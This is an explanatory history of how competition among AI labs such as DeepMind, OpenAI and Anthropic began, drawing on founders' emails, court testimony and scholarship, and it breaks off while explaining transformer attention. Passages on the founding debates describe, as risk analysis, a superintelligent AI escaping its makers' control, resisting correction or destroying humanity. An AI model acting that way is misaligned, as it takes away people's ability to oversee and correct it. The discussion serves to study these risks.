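# How the Race Among AI Labs to Build Large Language Models Began

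## The labs, the models and what is meant by a race

Between 2010 and 2023 a handful of organisations, chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, began competing to build ever larger artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several started with a stated public purpose, such as OpenAI's aim that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and some of their founders said they thought the technology was dangerous. Participants, journalists and scholars still disagree about why these organisations ended up competing, whether they would have done so without OpenAI, and what happened to their founding purposes once the work became expensive. "Lab" here means an organisation, or a division of a company, that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

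### Language models in plain words

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers stored in the program, combines the results and passes them on. The stored numbers are called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. The computer feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with many more examples.

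A large language model is a neural network with very many parameters that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the text contains the sentence "She filled the kettle to make tea", the network might be given the words up to "make". It then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.30 to "coffee", 0.20 to "tea" and 0.01 to "soup", with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Because the actual next word is "tea", the error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of 0.20, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the parameters slightly so that "tea" might get 0.25 next time, which lowers the loss to about 1.39. Real models work with fragments of words as well as whole words. The trained model writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

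Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and also the hardware that performs it, mostly the graphics chips known as GPUs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two GPUs in a bedroom at his parents' house. By 2026 a single data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, held more than 220,000. Both figures come from R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*. Scaling is the practice of improving a model by increasing its parameters, training data and compute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has dominated the field for at least a decade because its performance improves steadily with more data and computing power.

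A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable in existence when its maker releases it, so the label expires quickly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. The labs differ on the details, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three of their definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks. None of the three specifies which humans, though matching an average person is much easier than matching the best specialist in each field.

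Money has depended on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan recount that leaked documents tied any declaration of AGI by OpenAI to $100 billion in profits, and under the companies' agreement Microsoft would not share in what came after AGI. Microsoft therefore had a reason to prefer a late date, while Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, had a reason to prefer an early one. Musk claimed in his filings that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was already a form of AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. When a founder speaks of reaching AGI first, it helps to know which definition the founder had in mind and what depended on it.

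### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain, a separate group inside Google, in 2011. Google merged the two in 2023 as Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and Dean left Google to co-found a research company that Alphabet has invested in.

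OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with eleven founders, among them Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the non-profit in control. In 2025 it replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and for years supplied its computing power. As of late 2026, Microsoft and the non-profit each own a little under a quarter of OpenAI, and Microsoft is free to pursue AGI independently.

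Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in January 2021. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory under Yann LeCun in 2013. Meta released the Llama family of language models between 2023 and 2025, and a newer division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, now makes its Muse models. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in March 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI now trades as SpaceXSI.

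These companies also buy from and invest in one another. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models. Alphabet and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares when the company listed.

### Timeline, 2010 to 2023

Most of these dates appear in R&D World's chronology. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) gives the month for GPT-3.

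- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2012: Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton publish AlexNet.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind, at a reported price of $400 million to $650 million.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and nine others found OpenAI.
- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo program beats Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design on which later language models rest.
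- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- 2019: OpenAI creates its capped-profit company, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- June 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a large language model.
- January 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion.
- March 2023: Anthropic releases Claude, and Musk incorporates xAI.
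- April 2023: Google merges Google Brain with DeepMind.

### Four contests under one name

Writers use "the AI race" for at least four different contests, and an argument about one often borrows its evidence from another.

One meaning of "race" is the contest to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of getting there before others. They add that a race needs a clear goal state, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think the plausible goal is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If both hold back, each scores 3. If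 both race, each scores 2. If only one races, that player scores 4 and the other 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2. The numbers only show which outcomes the players prefer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this ranking is wrong because a hurried AGI could ruin the winner too. In 2025 they also doubted that any race to AGI had begun.

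The contest to train the largest language model is much easier to observe than the race for AGI, because anyone can compare parameter counts or compute where labs publish them. It has no defined end. The two contests are also distinct because labs could share the goal of AGI but disagree about whether language models were the way to reach it. DeepMind's founders, for example, wanted general-purpose AI from the start and pursued it first through games. In 2020, the year of GPT-3, DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set.

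The labs also compete for users and revenue, which doesn't require anyone to believe in AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what an early entrant stands to gain: market share, the best staff and data, and influence over industry standards. It also describes how this competition reduces safety work. A company that spends less on safety improves its expected market position, so its competitors cut their own spending to keep up. They all end up with less safety work than they wanted and roughly the market positions they started with.

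The last contest is between countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's declaration in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and says the US–China race began as a fiction. On that view, the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States.

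The same test can be applied to all four. A race is a contest in which at least two parties change their pace, spending or caution because of what the other is doing or is feared to be doing. Fear is included because a mistaken belief about a competitor can affect spending as much as a correct one. This definition is looser than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's because it requires no finish line, so a commercial scramble can qualify. But it is stricter than everyday usage because each party must be responding to the other. Two labs that both build bigger models because chips have become cheaper are not racing. Nor is a country that speeds up against a rival that takes no notice, although it may start a race by doing so. Google's merger of its two AI groups in April 2023 was part of an effort to speed up after ChatGPT, so it is evidence that Google was responding to OpenAI. To show that the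 two were racing, we would also need evidence that OpenAI changed its own plans because of Google.

### What the evidence is worth

The test depends on a lab's reasons for building a model, which are harder to document than release dates. Technical papers are good evidence of what a lab built and when, but they seldom record why its managers funded the work.

The best evidence of motive is private email from the time, because its writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Much of the email now public came out through Musk's litigation against OpenAI, which he began in March 2024, withdrew that June and revived in August. Each side chose the messages that helped its case, so a damning message may appear without the reply that softened it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

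Witnesses at that trial testified under oath, but they were recalling events up to a decade old in a case where Musk's lawyers sought as much as $150 billion. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust than the rest. R&D World reports two from Musk, who conceded that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models and ranked his own company behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

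Company blog posts published during the lawsuit are advocacy. They can be accurate, and the emails they reproduce are useful, but the commentary on those emails served a legal purpose. Posts from before the dispute better show what a lab wanted the public to believe at the time.

Books and long magazine articles describe private scenes, such as a warning over lunch or a phone call. They rely mostly on interviews with the people present, who by then knew which decisions had proved important and had reputations to protect. These accounts are decent evidence that a meeting took place but weaker evidence of the exact words. When several books tell the same story, it may come from the same person.

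Scholars define their terms and show their sources, so their claims are easier to check, though many of those sources are the same emails and interviews. Scholars also have their own positions. Rendall and colleagues, for example, want to dissuade the United States from racing. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

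### The rival accounts

Five explanations for the race focus on the labs and the people around them. OpenAI's founders say they feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control AGI alone, and that they set up a rival to prevent it. The scaling explanation is that models improved so reliably as they grew that anyone with enough money had a reason to build a bigger one. The commercial explanation is that Microsoft's investment, Google's need to protect its business and the success of ChatGPT turned a research field into a commercial competition. A fourth explanation is that people worried about AI risk helped create the labs they came to fear, through their warnings, money and recruits. Critics of the industry argue that ambition for power and an ideology about AGI drove the founders, and that their public missions gave them cover.

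The national account looks outside the labs, to competition between the United States and China.

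## The founders' account: a rival to Google and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders have given much the same reasons for starting the lab since 2015. They say they believed AGI was coming whatever they did and Google, through DeepMind, was closest to it. They did not trust Google to control such a technology alone. They thought nobody could stop the work, so the safest course was to start a rival that had no shareholders to enrich and would share its results widely. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) still attributes the founding partly to the backers' distrust of Google.

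Private emails from 2015 and 2016 support much of this account. They also show that the founders wanted to reach AGI first, a goal they left out of their public announcement.

### DeepMind and its sale to Google

In 2010, when few people were interested in AI, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman set out to build AGI. Their plan was to solve intelligence and then solve everything else. Asked about the plan in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". DeepMind presented itself more modestly on its website at the time of its sale to Google. The site described "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and listed simulations, e-commerce and games as the first commercial uses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*.

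The three founders believed that AI was dangerous and that knowing this made them the right people to build it. Metz, Weise and colleagues report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Suleyman saw no contradiction, because the aim was to reduce the harms, not to halt the work. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind quoted at length in a LessWrong *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis also wanted there to be only one such project, with elite scientists gathered in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence without competitors. People in the field call this arrangement a "singleton".

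Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against misuse of its technology. An auction in 2012 changed his mind. Hinton and his two students had just published AlexNet, and the Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three $12 million to join. Hinton invited other bids. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, Microsoft gave up twice, and Hinton stopped the sale at $44 million while Baidu was still bidding, because the three preferred Google. A start-up could not pay such prices for researchers. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis also disliked raising money, his first large investor had declined to put in more, and Google made a credible promise of computing power.

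DeepMind's founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI DeepMind produced. Metz and colleagues write that Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions, so the founders sold to Google in January 2014. Mallaby writes that they also turned Facebook down because Hassabis decided Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

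The oversight board was a weak safeguard. It first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale. DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who sat on it or what it discussed. DeepMind's founders had asked for an independent board, but when the paper asked Hassabis in January 2016 whether he would make any of this public, he called it "an internal board". So the people who later distrusted Google's promises had some reason to, although most of what they said at the time was about one man's opinions.

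### Musk and Page

Musk learned to fear AI partly from Hassabis. The two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep watch on it, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023). The extract quotes Hassabis confirming the visit.

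Musk then told Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, about DeepMind, and may have helped prompt the purchase he later tried to prevent. When Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for their own bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. Isaacson writes that Musk warned Hassabis against letting Page control the future of AI. The bid never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider.

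Musk testified in court in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Page meant someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The insult is fairly well attested, because other guests at a birthday party in the Napa Valley overheard the argument and Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who attended.

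Accounts differ on when the argument took place. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before the sale of DeepMind. Metz and colleagues place it at his party in July 2015, and Musk also gave the year as 2015 in his testimony. If the later date is right, the insult could have hardened Musk's resolve but could not have started the project, because Altman had already proposed the new lab and Musk had already agreed to a plan for it. Musk and Page may well have had the same argument more than once, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively.

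Accounts also differ on what Page argued. Metz and colleagues report that he predicted many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. In Isaacson's version, he said machines that surpassed people would simply be the next stage of evolution. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as the AI survived. Musk's memory is the only source for that remark, and neither Isaacson nor Metz and colleagues quote Page's own recollection of the evening. Musk also says the friendship ended because he recruited Sutskever from Google, whereas Metz and colleagues report that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party.

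Musk's estimates of Google's lead deserve similar caution. He told an interviewer that Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world", a figure Fortune (2023) repeated. By the time of the trial, he was saying that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Neither statement is based on a count. But the 2012 auction shows how easily Google could outbid a start-up, and the emails show that Musk held this view of Google at the time.

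### The emails, May 2015 to February 2016

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised the idea in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and guessed that he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the court file, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*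 presents them in order with the later emails.

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would aim "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. The group would keep discussing which work to publish as open source, meaning code that anyone may use and alter. Altman also had a letter calling for regulation, and suggested holding it back until the lab was under way. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

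Seven weeks later, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and soon a donor to OpenAI, also attended. Mallaby writes that Hassabis believed the two men were listening to DeepMind's plans in good faith, but that they then used what they heard to double-cross him. The June emails make Musk's conduct look worse, because they show that he had agreed to start a competitor before the meeting.

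By November Altman had proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, whose consent would be required to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted more distance from Y Combinator and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, so the purely charitable form was less settled than it appeared at launch. On 22 November Greg Brockman, who was making the job offers, sent Musk a draft announcement. Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and should announce a commitment of $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

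The larger figure was more about reputation than budget. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, but Fortune (2015) described the commitment as "the $1 billion donated". According to Roytburg, Musk had given at least $38 million by the time he left, which is under 4 per cent of the sum he had offered to guarantee.

OpenAI launched on 11 December, during NIPS, the field's main research conference. That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone the next day to kill the project, and that its people were "literally cornering people" at the conference. He asked to raise every salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman confirmed it a little over an hour before the announcement. The next day OpenAI raised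 the founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

Brockman listed competitors' pay and job offers in an email of 21 February 2016. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI wanted to hire next, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk told Brockman to offer more. Unless OpenAI hired the world's best people, Musk wrote on 22 February, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

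Three days earlier Musk had said that DeepMind probably had a more than 10 per cent chance of "creating a deep mind" within two to three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever, who knew the research better, did not object to the urgency but did not share Musk's timetable. He replied that the field still lacked key ideas and that progress depended more on top people than on massive computing clusters.

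### The public announcement

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit whose goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish. It also said that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

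OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Google, DeepMind, the aim of creating the first general AI, or the board's power to withhold dangerous work. Brockman's emails suggest that these omissions were meant to help with recruiting. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company, mainly because this would appeal to the researchers he hoped to hire. Musk also told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. Many of these researchers worked for Google, so an announcement that described a race against it would have worked badly.

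The fear of concentrated power faded over successive drafts of the announcement. On 8 December Musk wrote of ensuring that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Altman revised this to say that AI should not be concentrated "in the hands of the few". The published text said only that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy of the press release dated the same day, has "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now omits "safely". A blogger quoted the shorter wording within a week of the launch, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI dropped the word years later.

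When the journalist Steven Levy asked, the founders named Google as their rival. Altman told him that a lab with no profit motive, unlike "a Google", could do what was best for humanity, and that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone and not "just Google". *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, reproduces the exchange. Press readers in December 2015 could have learned that OpenAI meant to counter Google, but the founders kept their ambition to reach AGI before Google to their emails.

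### Four premises

The case for founding OpenAI needs four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Control by Google alone is worse than control by several parties.
3. A new lab can become good enough to matter.
4. A new lab will not make the work faster or less safe.

Altman gave no reasons for his claim that AI was unstoppable, but competition among companies was one. Four companies, one of them Chinese, had bid for Hinton's team in 2012, and no single company could have ended the research by giving it up. Musk met President Obama in May 2015 to urge regulation and came away convinced that nothing would follow, though the main source for this is his own account to Isaacson and, later, to the court. One discouraging meeting is weak evidence about what governments could do. Even if AI could not be stopped, it might have been slowed.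 If some fifty researchers mattered as much as Altman supposed, the pace depended a good deal on where they chose to work and how fast they worked. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book makes the related point that states more hostile to each other than today's United States and China managed to sign nuclear treaties. The emails contain no sign that the founders considered a slower pace.

The founders had a real argument that AI would be safer in several hands than in one. Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman discussed over dinner whether a few corporate systems or many independent ones would be safer, and chose the many because the systems would check one another. Altman similarly told Levy that nothing could counter a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it. Musk's complaint about a "one mind" philosophy also had some basis, since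 Hassabis did favour a single project. During the 2017 fight over control, two of the founders wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they had the same worry about Musk.

But this argument assumes that the owner of an AI can control it. Hassabis wanted a single project because a team with no competitor can take its time. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab that builds a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, independently of the others, and that one loss is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent with one lab and about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) with five, even if none of them cuts corners to keep up. Having more labs with a superintelligence protects against a bad owner but makes an accident more likely, so the founders' premise depends on which danger is more likely. Alexander thought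 the founders had ranked these dangers in the wrong order. He pointed out that Microsoft Windows had once looked like a permanent monopoly and was not, and that governments tend to act against companies that grow too powerful. He also thought that even Google taking over the world would be far less bad than human extinction.

The founders' own remedy would also have concentrated control rather than distributing it. Under Altman's plan of June 2015, five wealthy men would have made the hardest decisions about the first AGI, and nobody outside the group could have overruled them. This might still have been better than leaving those decisions to Page.

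The claim that a new lab could matter was the riskiest of the four in 2015, and it has held up best. Musk told the founding team they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Yet they had recruited Sutskever from Google, and by September 2016 Altman had draft terms from Microsoft for discounted computing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". This success proved that OpenAI could compete, but the founders' argument also depended on OpenAI making the outcome safer, which takes a different skill.

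The last premise is the weakest. The published emails from before the launch contain no discussion of how DeepMind might respond to a rival, except on salaries. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an online essay, argues that however dangerous DeepMind was without a credible competitor, it is more dangerous with one. OpenAI's published results would also help others catch up, and some of them might care less about safety than DeepMind did. Judging by the emails, OpenAI was setting pay in response to DeepMind within a day of its own launch, and within ten weeks Musk was demanding urgency for the same reason. DeepMind's response to OpenAI is harder to establish. Altman's report of counteroffers was second-hand, and the anger Mallaby describes in Hassabis doesn't show that DeepMind changed its pace. The founders could fairly say in their defence that the hurry had begun without them. Alexander,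 a critic of their plan, had spoken to people in the field and gathered that several teams were already moving faster than anyone had expected.

### Alexander's objection and the meaning of "open"

Alexander mainly objected to the promise to give the research away. His Slate Star Codex post, published on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, imagines a race between two scientists. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers all joining Dr. Good. Open research removes that advantage. If Dr. Good publishes the principles and pauses to test, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on,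 so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

The objection depends on two further ideas. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in weeks. Alexander argued that this was plausible because evolution took a very long time to produce apes and very little to get from apes to people, which suggests that the last step may need only more of the same ingredients. In a hard takeoff, there is no period in which many people own AIs of similar strength, so the checks and balances the founders relied on never form. The second is the control problem, the difficulty of getting a powerful AI to do what its makers meant and of correcting it if it resists. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach makes good sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy, but he thought the founders were risking humanity's survival on both being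 true.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need computing on a large scale. If so, the plans alone would be of little use to a careless amateur, and secret projects at rich organisations would be the greater worry. The cost of training large models since then has supported Hibbard's argument, but it does not fully justify openness, because a rich organisation can also be careless. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good, but warned that sharing code and science could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived, when a leader would most need time for safety. That August, Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that the AI safety community was also divided over openness.

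OpenAI's founders answered Alexander in private, after Hassabis prompted them. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Earlier releases of the email redacted Hassabis's name, but an exhibit from the 2026 trial, in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identifies him.

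Sutskever replied within the hour and mostly agreed. He accepted that if AI advanced suddenly, and if making it safe took extra work, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

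That was very different from what Altman had told Levy three weeks before, that any of the lab's work would be available to everyone, but it was not quite a reversal. The plan of June 2015 had left open what to publish, and the November draft gave the board a veto over dangerous releases. By March 2016 Brockman was ready to tell a fact checker from *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the wording. The founders had always kept the right to withhold their work, but they were slow to publicize that right because openness was helping them hire.

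Sutskever's reply addresses Dr. Amoral's download but not the race between the labs, which was the other half of the objection. It also undercuts the founders' case against Google. They had argued that many people should hold powerful AI so that no one could dominate. If a lab shares the benefits but keeps the science to itself, whoever runs the lab keeps control, and the lab is asking the public to trust that group more than it trusts Google.

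## The scaling account: bigger models kept getting better

According to the scaling account, researchers found that a language model's errors fell by predictable amounts as they gave it more parameters, text and compute. Any lab with enough money could then expect a bigger budget to produce a better model, whatever its mission and whether or not it shared the founders' fear of Google. Several organisations had the money, so they all spent more. On this account, the quarrels among Musk, Page and Hassabis made little difference to the result.

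Jeremy Andrews, who runs a software consultancy, gives a popular version of this account in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*. He argues that insiders at the big labs "had mathematical proof that scaling worked" years before ChatGPT, and that anyone could have read it in published papers. "Proof" is too strong, because a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to experimental results, and those who fitted the best-known one expected it to fail at some size. But the account is supported by the fact that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI began with different purposes and all ended up building the same kind of model in much the same way.

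The scaling account fits the order of events less well. In 2015 OpenAI's founders already wanted to beat DeepMind, and by 2017 they wanted computing power on Google's scale, but the best-known scaling law dates from 2020. In 2017 OpenAI was also not planning to reach AGI through language.

### OpenAI's first plan was games

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed Musk a list of some of the problems the field had to solve to reach human-level AI. "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now," he wrote. OpenAI (2024) published this email and the ones that follow in a post during Musk's lawsuit.

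Sutskever had earlier ranked talent above computing clusters, but by June 2017 he thought that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster could only run more experiments at once, an advantage so small that a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, making it a hundred times bigger than a single machine could run in a similar time. A lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months.

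OpenAI wanted them mainly for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Its program learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself. The opponent improves whenever the program does, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. Sutskever called self-play a key path to AGI and said it produced "something out of nothing". Each experiment on a simpler one-on-one version of the game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

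In his memo of 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought the speed of the hardware limited what researchers could discover, because breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, he argued, researchers can't keep it all in their heads, and if it takes less time, they simply use a bigger model.

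In the memo, Sutskever also estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, and wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" through specialised chips, one of which might put it on an almost equal footing with Google. These figures are a competitor's guesses and may be wrong, but they show that OpenAI was planning its spending around Google's more than two years before the 2020 scaling law. Such planning is one half of the test for a race.

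OpenAI released these emails to show that it had needed billions of dollars, so the selection probably exaggerates how much its founders talked about compute. It had no such reason to emphasize their faith in games, so the evidence for that is easier to trust. That faith lasted into 2018. In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota, and the following January Brockman told Musk that self-play was a "credible path" which Dota and AlphaGo had validated. He listed the field's top breakthroughs of the previous five years, including image generators and machine translation, but left out the transformer, which Google researchers had published seven months earlier.

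Language appears as good news only in an update Altman sent Musk on 17 December 2018, where it follows items about a Dota tournament and a robot hand. Altman wrote, "We are also making fast progress on language." He hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot.

### How the transformer works

Google's researchers designed the transformer to translate between languages. The best translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises the sentence so far, so it can't start on word 100 until it has finished word 99. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, and processing words in order wastes most of that speed.

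In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced the running summary with attention, a four-step operation that lets the network combine information from any two words directly.

1. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help to interpret the word, the key encodes what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information.
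2. It compares a word's query with the key of every word by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It divides each total by the square root of the length of the list, which keeps the scores from growing too large.
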